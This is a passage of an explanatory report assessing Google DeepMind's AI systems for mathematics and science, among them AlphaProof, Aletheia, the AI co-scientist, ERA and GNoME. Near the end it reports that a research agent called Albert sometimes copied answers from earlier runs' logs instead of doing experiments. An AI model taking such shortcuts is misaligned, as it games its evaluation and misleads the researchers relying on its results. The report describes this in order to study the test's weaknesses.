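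AlphaProof treats proving a statement as a game. The position is a list of goals, with the facts available for each one, and a move is a tactic, a short Lean command that changes the goals. Suppose the goal is to show that every natural number is even or odd. An induction tactic replaces it with two smaller goals, proving the claim for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new goals, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

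A neural network takes the current goals as input and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will need. A search much like AlphaGo Zero's uses these outputs to choose which lines of proof to explore. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into parts that all need proofs. AlphaProof therefore works first on the part that looks hardest, and it scores a finished proof by its longest branch. If the first step creates two goals that take 3 and 7 further steps, the score is −8.

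The network learned first from general text about code and mathematics, then from Lean proofs written by people, and finally from its own proofs. A scheduler prioritised statements that AlphaProof had not solved, or had solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches for difficult ones. Every successful proof or disproof became training data. Chen and Jiang put the computation at tens of thousands of TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one chip running for a day.

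AlphaProof also trains while it attempts a very hard problem. A language model generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and versions with slightly different assumptions. AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original together, often for days, until it finds a proof.

AlphaProof's training is a real self-improving loop, because a better prover can prove harder statements, and those proofs make better training data. But the loop improves only AlphaProof's skill at proving, not at designing provers. People designed the network, the search and the scoring.

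Google has not released AlphaProof's code or training data, but Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt the same kind of search and training loop at Charles University in Prague with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing. With 16 attempts per problem, their system proved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of competition and undergraduate problems. They also found that a software interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they re-checked every proof as a stand-alone Lean file. Even when a proof checker is perfect, the software around it can evidently have loopholes, as AlphaEvolve's evaluators can.

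### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth seven points. AlphaProof could not attempt the geometry problems because Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained too little geometry of that kind. Google DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry, for those problems.

AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a program that works out everything that follows from a diagram by fixed rules. When the rules yield nothing more, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the program tries again. According to Chen and Jiang, the first version trained on over 100 million artificial problems and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in a test. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024)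 reports that the second version could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53 per cent for the first.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of it. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped mark the answers, called one of AlphaProof's constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

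A year later, Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which solved five of the six problems. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | Ordinary language |
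| Time | From under a minute to three days per problem | The contest's limit of two 4.5-hour sessions |
| Form of the proofs | Formal, with a computer check | Ordinary language, for human markers |

The 2024 conditions were much easier for the machines than for the students, who had nine hours in total. Translating the problems by hand also mattered, because a wrong translation, though harmless in training, means solving the wrong problem in a contest.

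AlphaProof also had help finding the answers it proved. A problem that asks for all pairs of numbers with some property can't be stated as a theorem in Lean without a proposed answer. According to the *Nature* paper, as quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the general model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers for such problems, and the correct one was always among them.

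### What Google gave up by leaving Lean

The 2025 result complicates the case for formal proof. Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without a perfect checker, and got a higher score than AlphaProof in less time. If the checker were the main advantage, we might expect AlphaProof to have done better. In the discussion opened by Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, a reader asked whether the result meant that AlphaProof's approach was lacking, but got no answer.

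The formal route also worked, and AlphaProof was no longer the only system using it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system built around search in Lean by another AI company, Harmonic, also reached the gold standard on the 2025 olympiad problems. Two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for American undergraduates, according to the same paper.

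The switch from Lean to ordinary language partly helps Google's argument about self-improvement. Most AI research can't be written in Lean, so a system that needed Lean at every step would be of limited use there. Deep Think's results suggest that a model can reason reliably for hours in ordinary language. But without Lean's guarantee that a proof is correct, people had to mark its work. Six solutions are easy to mark, but thousands of research-level proofs would be hard, and a system that trains on its own unmarked work may learn to repeat its mistakes.

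The two approaches have since partly merged, with general models writing the proofs and Lean checking them. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), for example, Deep Think wrote a proof about plasma physics, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The mathematician in charge found Deep Think excellent for the first proof but not terribly useful afterwards.

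### From contests to research

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a person can work out within a few hours, while a research problem may have no solution or may need ideas nobody has had yet.

Google DeepMind's work on fluids used neural networks, without Lean or a language model. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), by Wang, Bennani and colleagues, including the outside mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Tristan Buckmaster, describes a search for singularities, where the equations of a moving fluid predict that some quantity becomes infinite. Unstable singularities are especially hard to find because the slightest change in the starting conditions keeps the fluid from reaching them. The team used neural networks to represent possible solutions and trained them to reduce the error in the equations, almost to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. They found new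 families of unstable singularities for flow through porous material and for equations closely related to those of a frictionless fluid. Numerical solutions this precise aren't proofs, but they can be the starting point for one. People chose the equations and designed the method, and used the networks as a tool to find the solutions.

Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think, followed a few months later and works far more independently. It writes a proof, has a language model look for errors, and revises or starts again, using web search to check the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) presents Aletheia and proposes grading such results on two scales. One records whether the work was mainly human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and the other rates its novelty from 0 (negligible) to 4 (a landmark).

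Google DeepMind's best autonomous result was a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights. The company rated it a 2, meaning publishable research, and claimed no 3s or 4s. These ratings are refreshingly modest for a company announcement, and they make later progress easier to judge.

Aletheia's largest test used the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Google DeepMind ran it on 700 that an online database listed as open. Mathematicians then graded 200 of the answers that had passed an automatic screen:

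- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question that Erdős had meant.
- 13 were correct in a meaningful sense.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Chen and Jiang's claim that Aletheia's use of search tools effectively ends hallucinations. Some of the 13 successes were new proofs and others were solutions that Aletheia had found in the literature, so, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving. Google's team concluded that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

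One of the new proofs solves Problem 1051, from 1980, which asks whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. Aletheia found the proof on its own, and Google DeepMind then extended the result with mathematicians. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned the resulting paper into 111 machine-checked lemmas and theorems.

Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had kept unpublished. Most of the experts Google consulted judged six of its solutions correct, although they disagreed about one. Aletheia gave no solution to the other four, which is much more useful to a mathematician than a wrong solution presented as correct.

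### Adding Lean back

AlphaProof Nexus removes the need for people to check proofs for errors. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of agents that write proofs in Lean and revise them when the checker reports an error. The most capable agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Two of the Erdős problems had been open for more than 50 years, according to ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026).

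Each problem cost a few hundred dollars, which is cheap, but the failed attempts cost money too. At $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the nine solutions would have cost about $12,000 each. That may still be less than the salary of a mathematician who spends months on one problem, though the mathematician could choose which problem to solve.

A basic agent that alternates between a language model and Lean solved the same nine problems, but it cost more to run on the hardest. This resembles what Gideoni and colleagues found when they compared code evolution with much simpler searches. A strong model with a reliable checker produces most of the results, and the elaborate machinery mainly saves money. Other groups can build such systems too. *h1* (2026), another prover, solved five of the six Nexus problems that its developers selected for comparison, and failed on the sixth only after Lean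 repeatedly ran out of time. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source system on about 3,800 open problems from published papers and solved about 200.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. The Decoder reported that the Nexus agents were good at exposing flawed statements. This is presumably because a badly stated problem often has a suspiciously easy proof. Mathematicians also told the team that failed attempts helped them understand a problem, since a formal sketch shows which steps are still missing.

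These success rates are difficult to compare because each group picked its own problems. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose 68 Erdős problems, still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each had $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, about two problems, and the other four scored zero. AI can clearly solve open problems, but at this price it still usually failed on the ones an expert most wants solved.

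Google DeepMind's strongest result came in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that Cogentic, an internal system of Gemini 4 agents, generated a proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, in work posted with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Some number systems lack unique factorisation into primes, and the class group measures how far a system is from having it. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 how these groups behave on average. Cogentic proved that, in one important family of number systems, the part of the group associated with the number 5 has an average size of exactly 2, as they predicted. On the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed, this would probably rate at least a 3, a major advance, compared with Aletheia's best of 2 in February.

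### Where Google DeepMind stands among its rivals

The most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from other laboratories.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for ordinary fluids can produce a singularity. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Google DeepMind contributed to neither result, though Buckmaster is linked to the laboratory through the 2025 fluid study, which he co-authored.

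In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Google DeepMind had no role in this work and had published nothing on this scale.

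On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude, and again Google DeepMind was not involved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

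The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Without Lean, checking an argument of that length would have taken years. People still had to make sure that the theorem in the file was the real Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

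Google DeepMind helped pioneer this approach with AlphaProof, which showed in 2024 that a system could learn from Lean well enough to solve olympiad problems. By the end of 2026, DeepMind was one of several laboratories with very strong mathematical systems, and its results weren't the most impressive. They are therefore weak evidence that DeepMind has a special route to self-improvement, and better evidence of what the whole field can now do.

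### Does skill in proof carry over to AI research?

Google's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* announces a programme that gives outside institutes access to Deep Think, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof, and promises a "powerful feedback loop between fundamental research and applied AI". Mathematics could feed back into AI by supplying theorems that lead to better algorithms, or by training models in skills that they then use elsewhere. Most of the theorems described above are far from anything that would help to train Gemini, so the case for a feedback loop depends on the skills.

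The main objection is that mathematics has a perfect checker and most AI research doesn't. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and one in 1,000 succeeds. It can expect about ten correct proofs, and Lean will identify them. A weaker checker that also passes 1 per cent of wrong answers would let through about 100 of them along with the ten correct ones, so an answer that passes would have only a one in eleven chance of being correct. Making more attempts wouldn't improve those odds, because the number of wrong answers that pass would increase at the same rate.

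The scaffold searches that Gideoni and colleagues tested went wrong in this way. A laboratory that uses 10,000 agents to look for ways to make a model more capable may also find mostly flukes.

Chen and Jiang raise a related objection. Rewarding correct proofs trains a model to be correct, but the reward does little to measure whether an idea is deep or worth pursuing, and nobody knows how to score those qualities. Choosing what to work on is a large part of research, and people chose the problems in nearly all of the work above.

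Skills learned from mathematics do seem to transfer to AI research. Deep Think is a version of a general model, and it reached the gold-medal standard without a formal checker. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) explains that Google trained the version it used for research with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. If that makes a model better at long chains of careful reasoning in general, it should also help with debugging a training run or spotting a flaw in an experiment. AI research also involves a good deal of mathematics.

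This is probably true to some extent, but the evidence doesn't show how large the effect is. Google trained Deep Think on many things at once, so we can't infer from its success how much the proofs contributed. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the proof data and one without, and compare them on real AI development tasks.

The transfer to code is more concrete. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, whose agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. Gorantala and colleagues wanted this kind of proof for AlphaEvolve's kernels. If AlphaProof Code can do the same for the kernels that train Gemini, Google could use AI-written code there with much less human checking. That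 would speed up one part of the partial loop, but proving that a kernel multiplies matrices correctly doesn't show that the model it trains will be any better.

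## Laboratory tests of the AI co-scientist and related tools

Google built its AI co-scientist for science that depends on physical experiments. Lean can check a proof in minutes, but testing whether a drug reduces scarring in liver tissue requires someone to grow the tissue and add the drug. The system proposes hypotheses and experiments, and people then test them. Google announced it in February 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in May 2026.

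### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist writes a goal in ordinary language and can add papers or restrictions. A supervisor agent then divides the work among several other agents, all of them running on Gemini with different instructions. Google DeepMind (2026) and Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, describe their jobs:

1. The generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses.
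2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would.
3. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate between them, and picks a winner each time.
4. The evolution agent combines and rewrites the hypotheses that rank highest, and the new versions enter the tournament.
5. The meta-review agent collects lessons from the reviews and debates for the other agents to use, and writes the final proposal.

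The ranking works like a chess rating. If two hypotheses have Elo ratings A and B, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,200 about ten times in eleven. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses some, and an unexpected result changes both ratings more than an expected one.

Google calls this process self-improving because feedback from each round goes into the prompts for the next, and the best ratings tend to rise the longer the system runs. The process improves the list of hypotheses without changing Gemini's weights, so a new project starts with the same model as the last one.

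Gemini assigns the ratings itself, so a rising rating could mean that the science is getting better, or only that the text is getting more persuasive to Gemini. Google compared the ratings with the right answers on a set of difficult science questions, and answers with higher ratings were more often correct. That is reassuring, but the answers to those questions were already known. One researcher interviewed by Nature (2025) said that having a critic among the agents tends to filter out ideas that make no sense. Laboratory tests matter because the critic can't catch ideas that make sense but are false.

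### Old drugs for leukaemia

In its first test, Google looked for existing drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Reusing approved drugs is attractive because doctors already know a lot about their safety. The AI co-scientist produced a ranked list, and cancer specialists chose five drugs from near the top to try on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the cells.

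None of these is a very surprising choice. Researchers had already studied binimetinib and pacritinib against leukaemia, and cerivastatin is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage. Google therefore also asked for candidates with no earlier evidence in this disease. The team tested three of them, and one worked, a compound called KIRA6. A concentration of 13 nanomolar halved cell survival in the most sensitive of three cell lines, while the other two required several hundred nanomolar. KIRA6 is a more original suggestion, but it is a research chemical, not an approved drug, so it has no safety record in patients.

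The result of three out of five is hard to judge because many cancer drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, and the test had no comparison group of drugs that the specialists had picked without the system. The specialists also chose from the system's list, so they deserve some of the credit. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* version adds drug combinations, and the initial validations have concentrated on biomedicine.

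### Scarring in miniature livers

The liver test included a comparison, though a very small one. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked the AI co-scientist for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He asked about epigenomic mechanisms, which are chemical changes that affect how active a gene is without altering the DNA. The system suggested drugs against three kinds of target: histone deacetylases (HDACs), an enzyme called DNMT1 and a protein called BRD4.

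Dolan reports that Peltz's group tested the drugs on hepatic organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human liver cells grown from stem cells. The molecule TGF-beta makes the organoids develop scarring, which drugs against HDACs and BRD4 strongly reduced. One of the HDAC drugs, vorinostat, which American regulators have approved for cancer, also seemed to help healthy liver cells grow. A DNMT1 drug was too toxic to be useful. Peltz had also chosen two targets himself because they had more support in the literature, but drugs against them did not reduce the scarring.

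Two of the AI co-scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. This is the right sort of comparison, but five targets can't settle much. If exactly two of the five worked and the targets had been assigned at random, both successes would have been among the system's three picks 30 per cent of the time.

The novelty of the finding is also disputed. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist, in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025), that all the drugs were well known to reduce scarring and that "there is nothing new here." Peltz searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which only seven mentioned vorinostat and only two had directly investigated it as a treatment. The two accounts are fairly consistent, since the AI co-scientist seems to have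 found an idea that was already in the literature but that hardly anyone had followed up. Picking out two papers from 180,000 is still useful.

Google paid for the tests with what Peltz called a small amount of funding, and several Google employees co-wrote the paper, which appeared in *Advanced Science* in 2025. Peltz's team is now studying whether vorinostat can reduce existing scarring, as most patients would need.

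### The bacterial puzzle

The best-known test used a question about bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that move from one bacterium to another. Some of this DNA travels inside the shell of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage also has a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. One family of these DNA stretches, called cf-PICIs, makes its own shells but no tails. Identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage can usually infect only a few.

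The group had found the answer after years of experiments. The shells leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from many different phages, and each tail fits different bacteria. A pending patent had kept this work unpublished, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), so it made a convenient test. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, point out that a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, so they asked a question they could already answer.

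After two days the system returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that the shells interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

The group had already published part of the answer. Its 2023 paper described how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and New Scientist reported that the system had been given that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The missing step was that the elements can also use tails floating outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said.

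That step was not trivial, though. The researchers put the question to other AI systems, and none found the answer. Some missed it even with the paper that described it. The human team's assumption about where the tails came from had also held the team back, and a list with the right idea at the top might have led them to drop that assumption sooner.

"Two days against ten years" is still a poor measure of the speedup. The system took two days to produce five plausible hypotheses, while the researchers spent much of their time on experiments to find out what was true. They would have needed many of the same experiments even if they had seen the list first. They also wrote the question after they knew which one mattered, and the comparison covers only that question.

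Another hypothesis on the list may be a better test, because nobody knew in advance whether it was right. *Sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that the other four hypotheses all made sense, and that the team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it.

### After the first three tests

The bacterial work appeared in *Cell* in 2025. Peer review makes it more likely that the experiments were sound, but three case studies don't establish a success rate. *Nature* published the main paper alongside one on Robin, a similar system from the non-profit FutureHouse that can also analyse some kinds of experimental data. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observed that both groups presented only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses that a particular drug would work for a particular disease.

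Google DeepMind (2026) published more case studies that month. Biologists used the system to look for factors that rejuvenate human cells, Clare Bryant used it to look for genetic triggers of new infectious diseases, and laboratories at MIT and Boston Children's Hospital used it to explore treatments for ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Calico, an Alphabet company that studies ageing, used it to connect scattered findings. It is encouraging that more laboratories now have experience with the system but, as with AlphaEvolve's results in Google's data centres, nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

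The AI co-scientist has also worked on AI, designing a way to use extra computing power on each answer. The resulting system beat six leading models on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Doctors who didn't know which system had written an answer also saw less potential for harm in its answers. This is closer to a partial self-improvement loop than any of the biology work, although it changes how people use a model without changing the model itself.

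### Writing scientific software against a score

A lot of science is done on computers with existing data, where a system can test an idea in minutes. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for this work, now called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Like AlphaEvolve, ERA has Gemini rewrite programs to raise a score that the user defines.

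ERA organises the versions of a program as a tree, with each version branching off the one it was rewritten from. When choosing which version to rewrite next, it favours high scores but also gives some preference to less explored branches. It can also use outside research ideas, including those from published papers and the AI co-scientist.

One of ERA's tasks was to combine data from single cells. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, but the results differ slightly between laboratories and batches. A good program removes these differences without removing the biological ones. ERA found 40 new methods that beat the best human-written ones on a public leaderboard. The best used one existing method to correct the measurements, and then another to match each cell with similar cells from every batch. It was about 14 per cent better than the best published method.

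ERA also wrote 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the official combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. ERA's models were tested on past data, while the groups behind the official forecast had the harder task of submitting predictions before anyone knew what would happen. A live season would be a fairer comparison. In another test, ERA wrote a program that correctly evaluated 17 of 19 difficult integrals on which a standard routine had failed.

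The saving in labour could be large. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), by a researcher who has spent years writing both kinds of software, describes how much time goes into testing ideas, comparing methods and debugging. These results are more convincing than the AI co-scientist's in one respect, because their scores come from data rather than from Gemini.

But ERA, like AlphaEvolve, depends on a good evaluator. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *CVEvolve* that such systems typically don't check each round's result on data hidden from the search. On the images they work with at Argonne National Laboratory, two programs can get similar scores even when one produces distortions that a person would notice at once.

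ERA is probably more relevant to AI development than the AI co-scientist is, since many of ERA's tasks amount to finding a better machine-learning method for some data. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that the tool helped build Computational Discovery, a prototype that Google has opened to a group of testers.

### GNoME and the count of new materials

A score can also come from a simulation of nature, and Google DeepMind's GNoME project showed that this can be fast but also misleading. GNoME, announced in November 2023, is a neural network that predicts the energy of a crystal. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. The network picked crystals that were likely to be stable, a physics simulation calculated their energies more accurately, and the results became training data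 for the next version of the network. Over several rounds, the share of its picks that the simulation confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

GNoME's training was a real self-improving loop, like AlphaProof's, and it ran quickly because a computer checked the results. Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, which it called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, and considered about 380,000 of them the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

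In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed Google DeepMind's list of compounds and found scant evidence of any that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and very scarce. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had shown a use for them. Google DeepMind stood by its paper.

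A robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making about 40 new materials with help from GNoME's predictions, which seemed to confirm the approach. But Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials was new. One common problem was disorder, in which two similar metals share the same places in a crystal at random. This often happens in real crystals, but the simulations put every atom in a fixed place. A compound that the simulations treat as new and ordered can therefore turn out to be a known, disordered one when it is made.

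Even so, GNoME's large list of candidates with calculated energies is a good place to start looking, and Palgrave still thinks AI can contribute a lot to science if experts in the field are involved. But GNoME got better at predicting the simulation's results, which was not what chemists wanted. Google DeepMind still describes GNoME in much the same way. In an essay on the laboratory's research, Kohli (2026) writes of "charting new universes of stable materials with GNoME".

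### Why experiments slow the loop

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans to open an automated laboratory in the UK in 2026. It would focus on materials, including superconductors, and Gemini would direct robots to make and examine hundreds of samples a day. This is a sensible response to GNoME's problem, because measurements of real samples would correct the simulation. But only results from the laboratory could show that it speeds up discovery.

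Making hundreds of samples a day is still slow compared with a computer. At 300 a day, making each of GNoME's 380,000 most stable crystals once would take about three and a half years, and many would need several attempts. Someone would then have to measure whether each sample conducts electricity well, survives heat or has other properties of interest.

Biology is even slower. Cells take days to divide, organoids take weeks to grow, and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait for patients to get better or worse. A laboratory with enough money can run many experiments at once, but it can't start one that depends on a result it doesn't have yet.

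AI can help by producing ideas faster or by producing better ones, and the second may be worth more. Suppose a group needs one month to develop an idea and three months to test it, and one idea in ten works. Working on one idea at a time, the group will need 40 months on average to get a success. If AI makes the ideas appear instantly, the average falls to 30 months. If AI instead raises the success rate to one in four but saves no time on each idea, the average falls to 16 months. With both improvements, it falls to 12 months of testing.

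The same arithmetic explains why a self-improvement loop that depends on natural science would be slow. An AI system might help find a better material for chips, and those chips might help people train a better AI system. But people would have to make the material, test it, work out how to manufacture it and build the factory before the next round could begin. Research on AI software avoids most of these delays, although long training runs also take time.

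### What a controlled comparison would need

Most claims about time saved rest on estimates. *Kosmos* (2025), for example, describes an AI system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Its collaborators estimated that one long run did the equivalent of six months of their own research. They may be right, but nobody gave the same task to a second group without the system. Independent scientists also found that about a fifth of the statements in its reports were inaccurate, so researchers lose some of the time saved if they have to find the errors.

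A better test would start with a pool of open questions and assign them at random to teams with and without the AI system. Both groups would get the same budget and time. The people running the experiments wouldn't know where a hypothesis came from, and the organisers would publish every failure. They would then compare how many new, confirmed findings each group produced per month or per pound. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 93 hypotheses in each group. Peltz's comparison had three hypotheses in one group and two in the other. A trial of the larger size would be expensive but possible with organoids or cell lines.

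Researchers at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, have run a cheaper kind of test. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds with made-up laws of chemistry, physics, genetics, ecology and cause and effect. No published paper could contain the answers, which avoids the main objection to the bacterial test. A system called Albert, running on various Gemini and GPT models, had up to 24 hours to design experiments and work out about five rules in each world.

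Newer models did much better than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the world of cause and effect, and GPT-5.5 found every rule in chemistry. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three out of five. These figures are generous because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs and did not penalize false rules. They are still decent evidence that the models can do more than repeat what they have read.

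In early runs, Albert sometimes looked for the answers in the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so the researchers had to isolate the runs from each other.

In Rowstron and Chadha's next test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material using noisy measurements, and it lost points for each experiment after the first 15. The researchers also wrote an ordinary optimisation program for comparison. Letting Albert write its own code or remember useful strategies from earlier runs brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. This difference hardly matters in a simulator, but a laboratory that can do one experiment a day would need more than five months for 159 experiments and five weeks for 35.

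## The case for open-endedness as a route to superhuman AI

In nearly all the work described so far, people chose the problem and an AI system looked for the answer. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue that any superhuman AI would also need open-endedness, the ability to keep making discoveries indefinitely. They claim that the ingredients for open-ended AI already exist. Their position paper defines open-endedness but reports no experiments.

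### What counts as open-ended

The definition involves an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what will come next. The products could be aircraft designs, Go strategies or scientific papers. Suppose the observer has seen the first t products and is trying to predict product number T, and write L(t, T) for the average error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

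- Novelty: for any t and T, there is a later product T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stops watching will find that predictions keep getting worse further ahead.
- Learnability: if t′ is later than t, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). The more the observer has seen, the better the prediction of any given future product.

Here is how three systems might do, measured by how often the observer is wrong. The figures for the research field are invented.

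| System | 10 items seen, predicting item 20 | 10 items seen, predicting item 100 | 19 items seen, predicting item 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The letters A, B, C, repeated for ever | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A growing research field | 40% | 90% | 10% |

The coin fails both tests, because the observer is wrong half the time no matter how many tosses they have seen. The letters fail too, because an observer who has spotted the pattern has nothing left to learn. The research field passes, because someone who knew only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but studying each stage makes the next less surprising.

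A system can also be surprising without being learnable. Hughes and colleagues imagine a television that shows random noise and occasionally switches to an unrelated kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help predict the next one.

Taken literally, the definition covers an infinite future, so nobody could confirm by observation that a system meets it. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept gaining new skills for about a month of training, then the novelty began to level off because the tasks weren't varied enough and its network was too small.

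### From open-ended search to ASI

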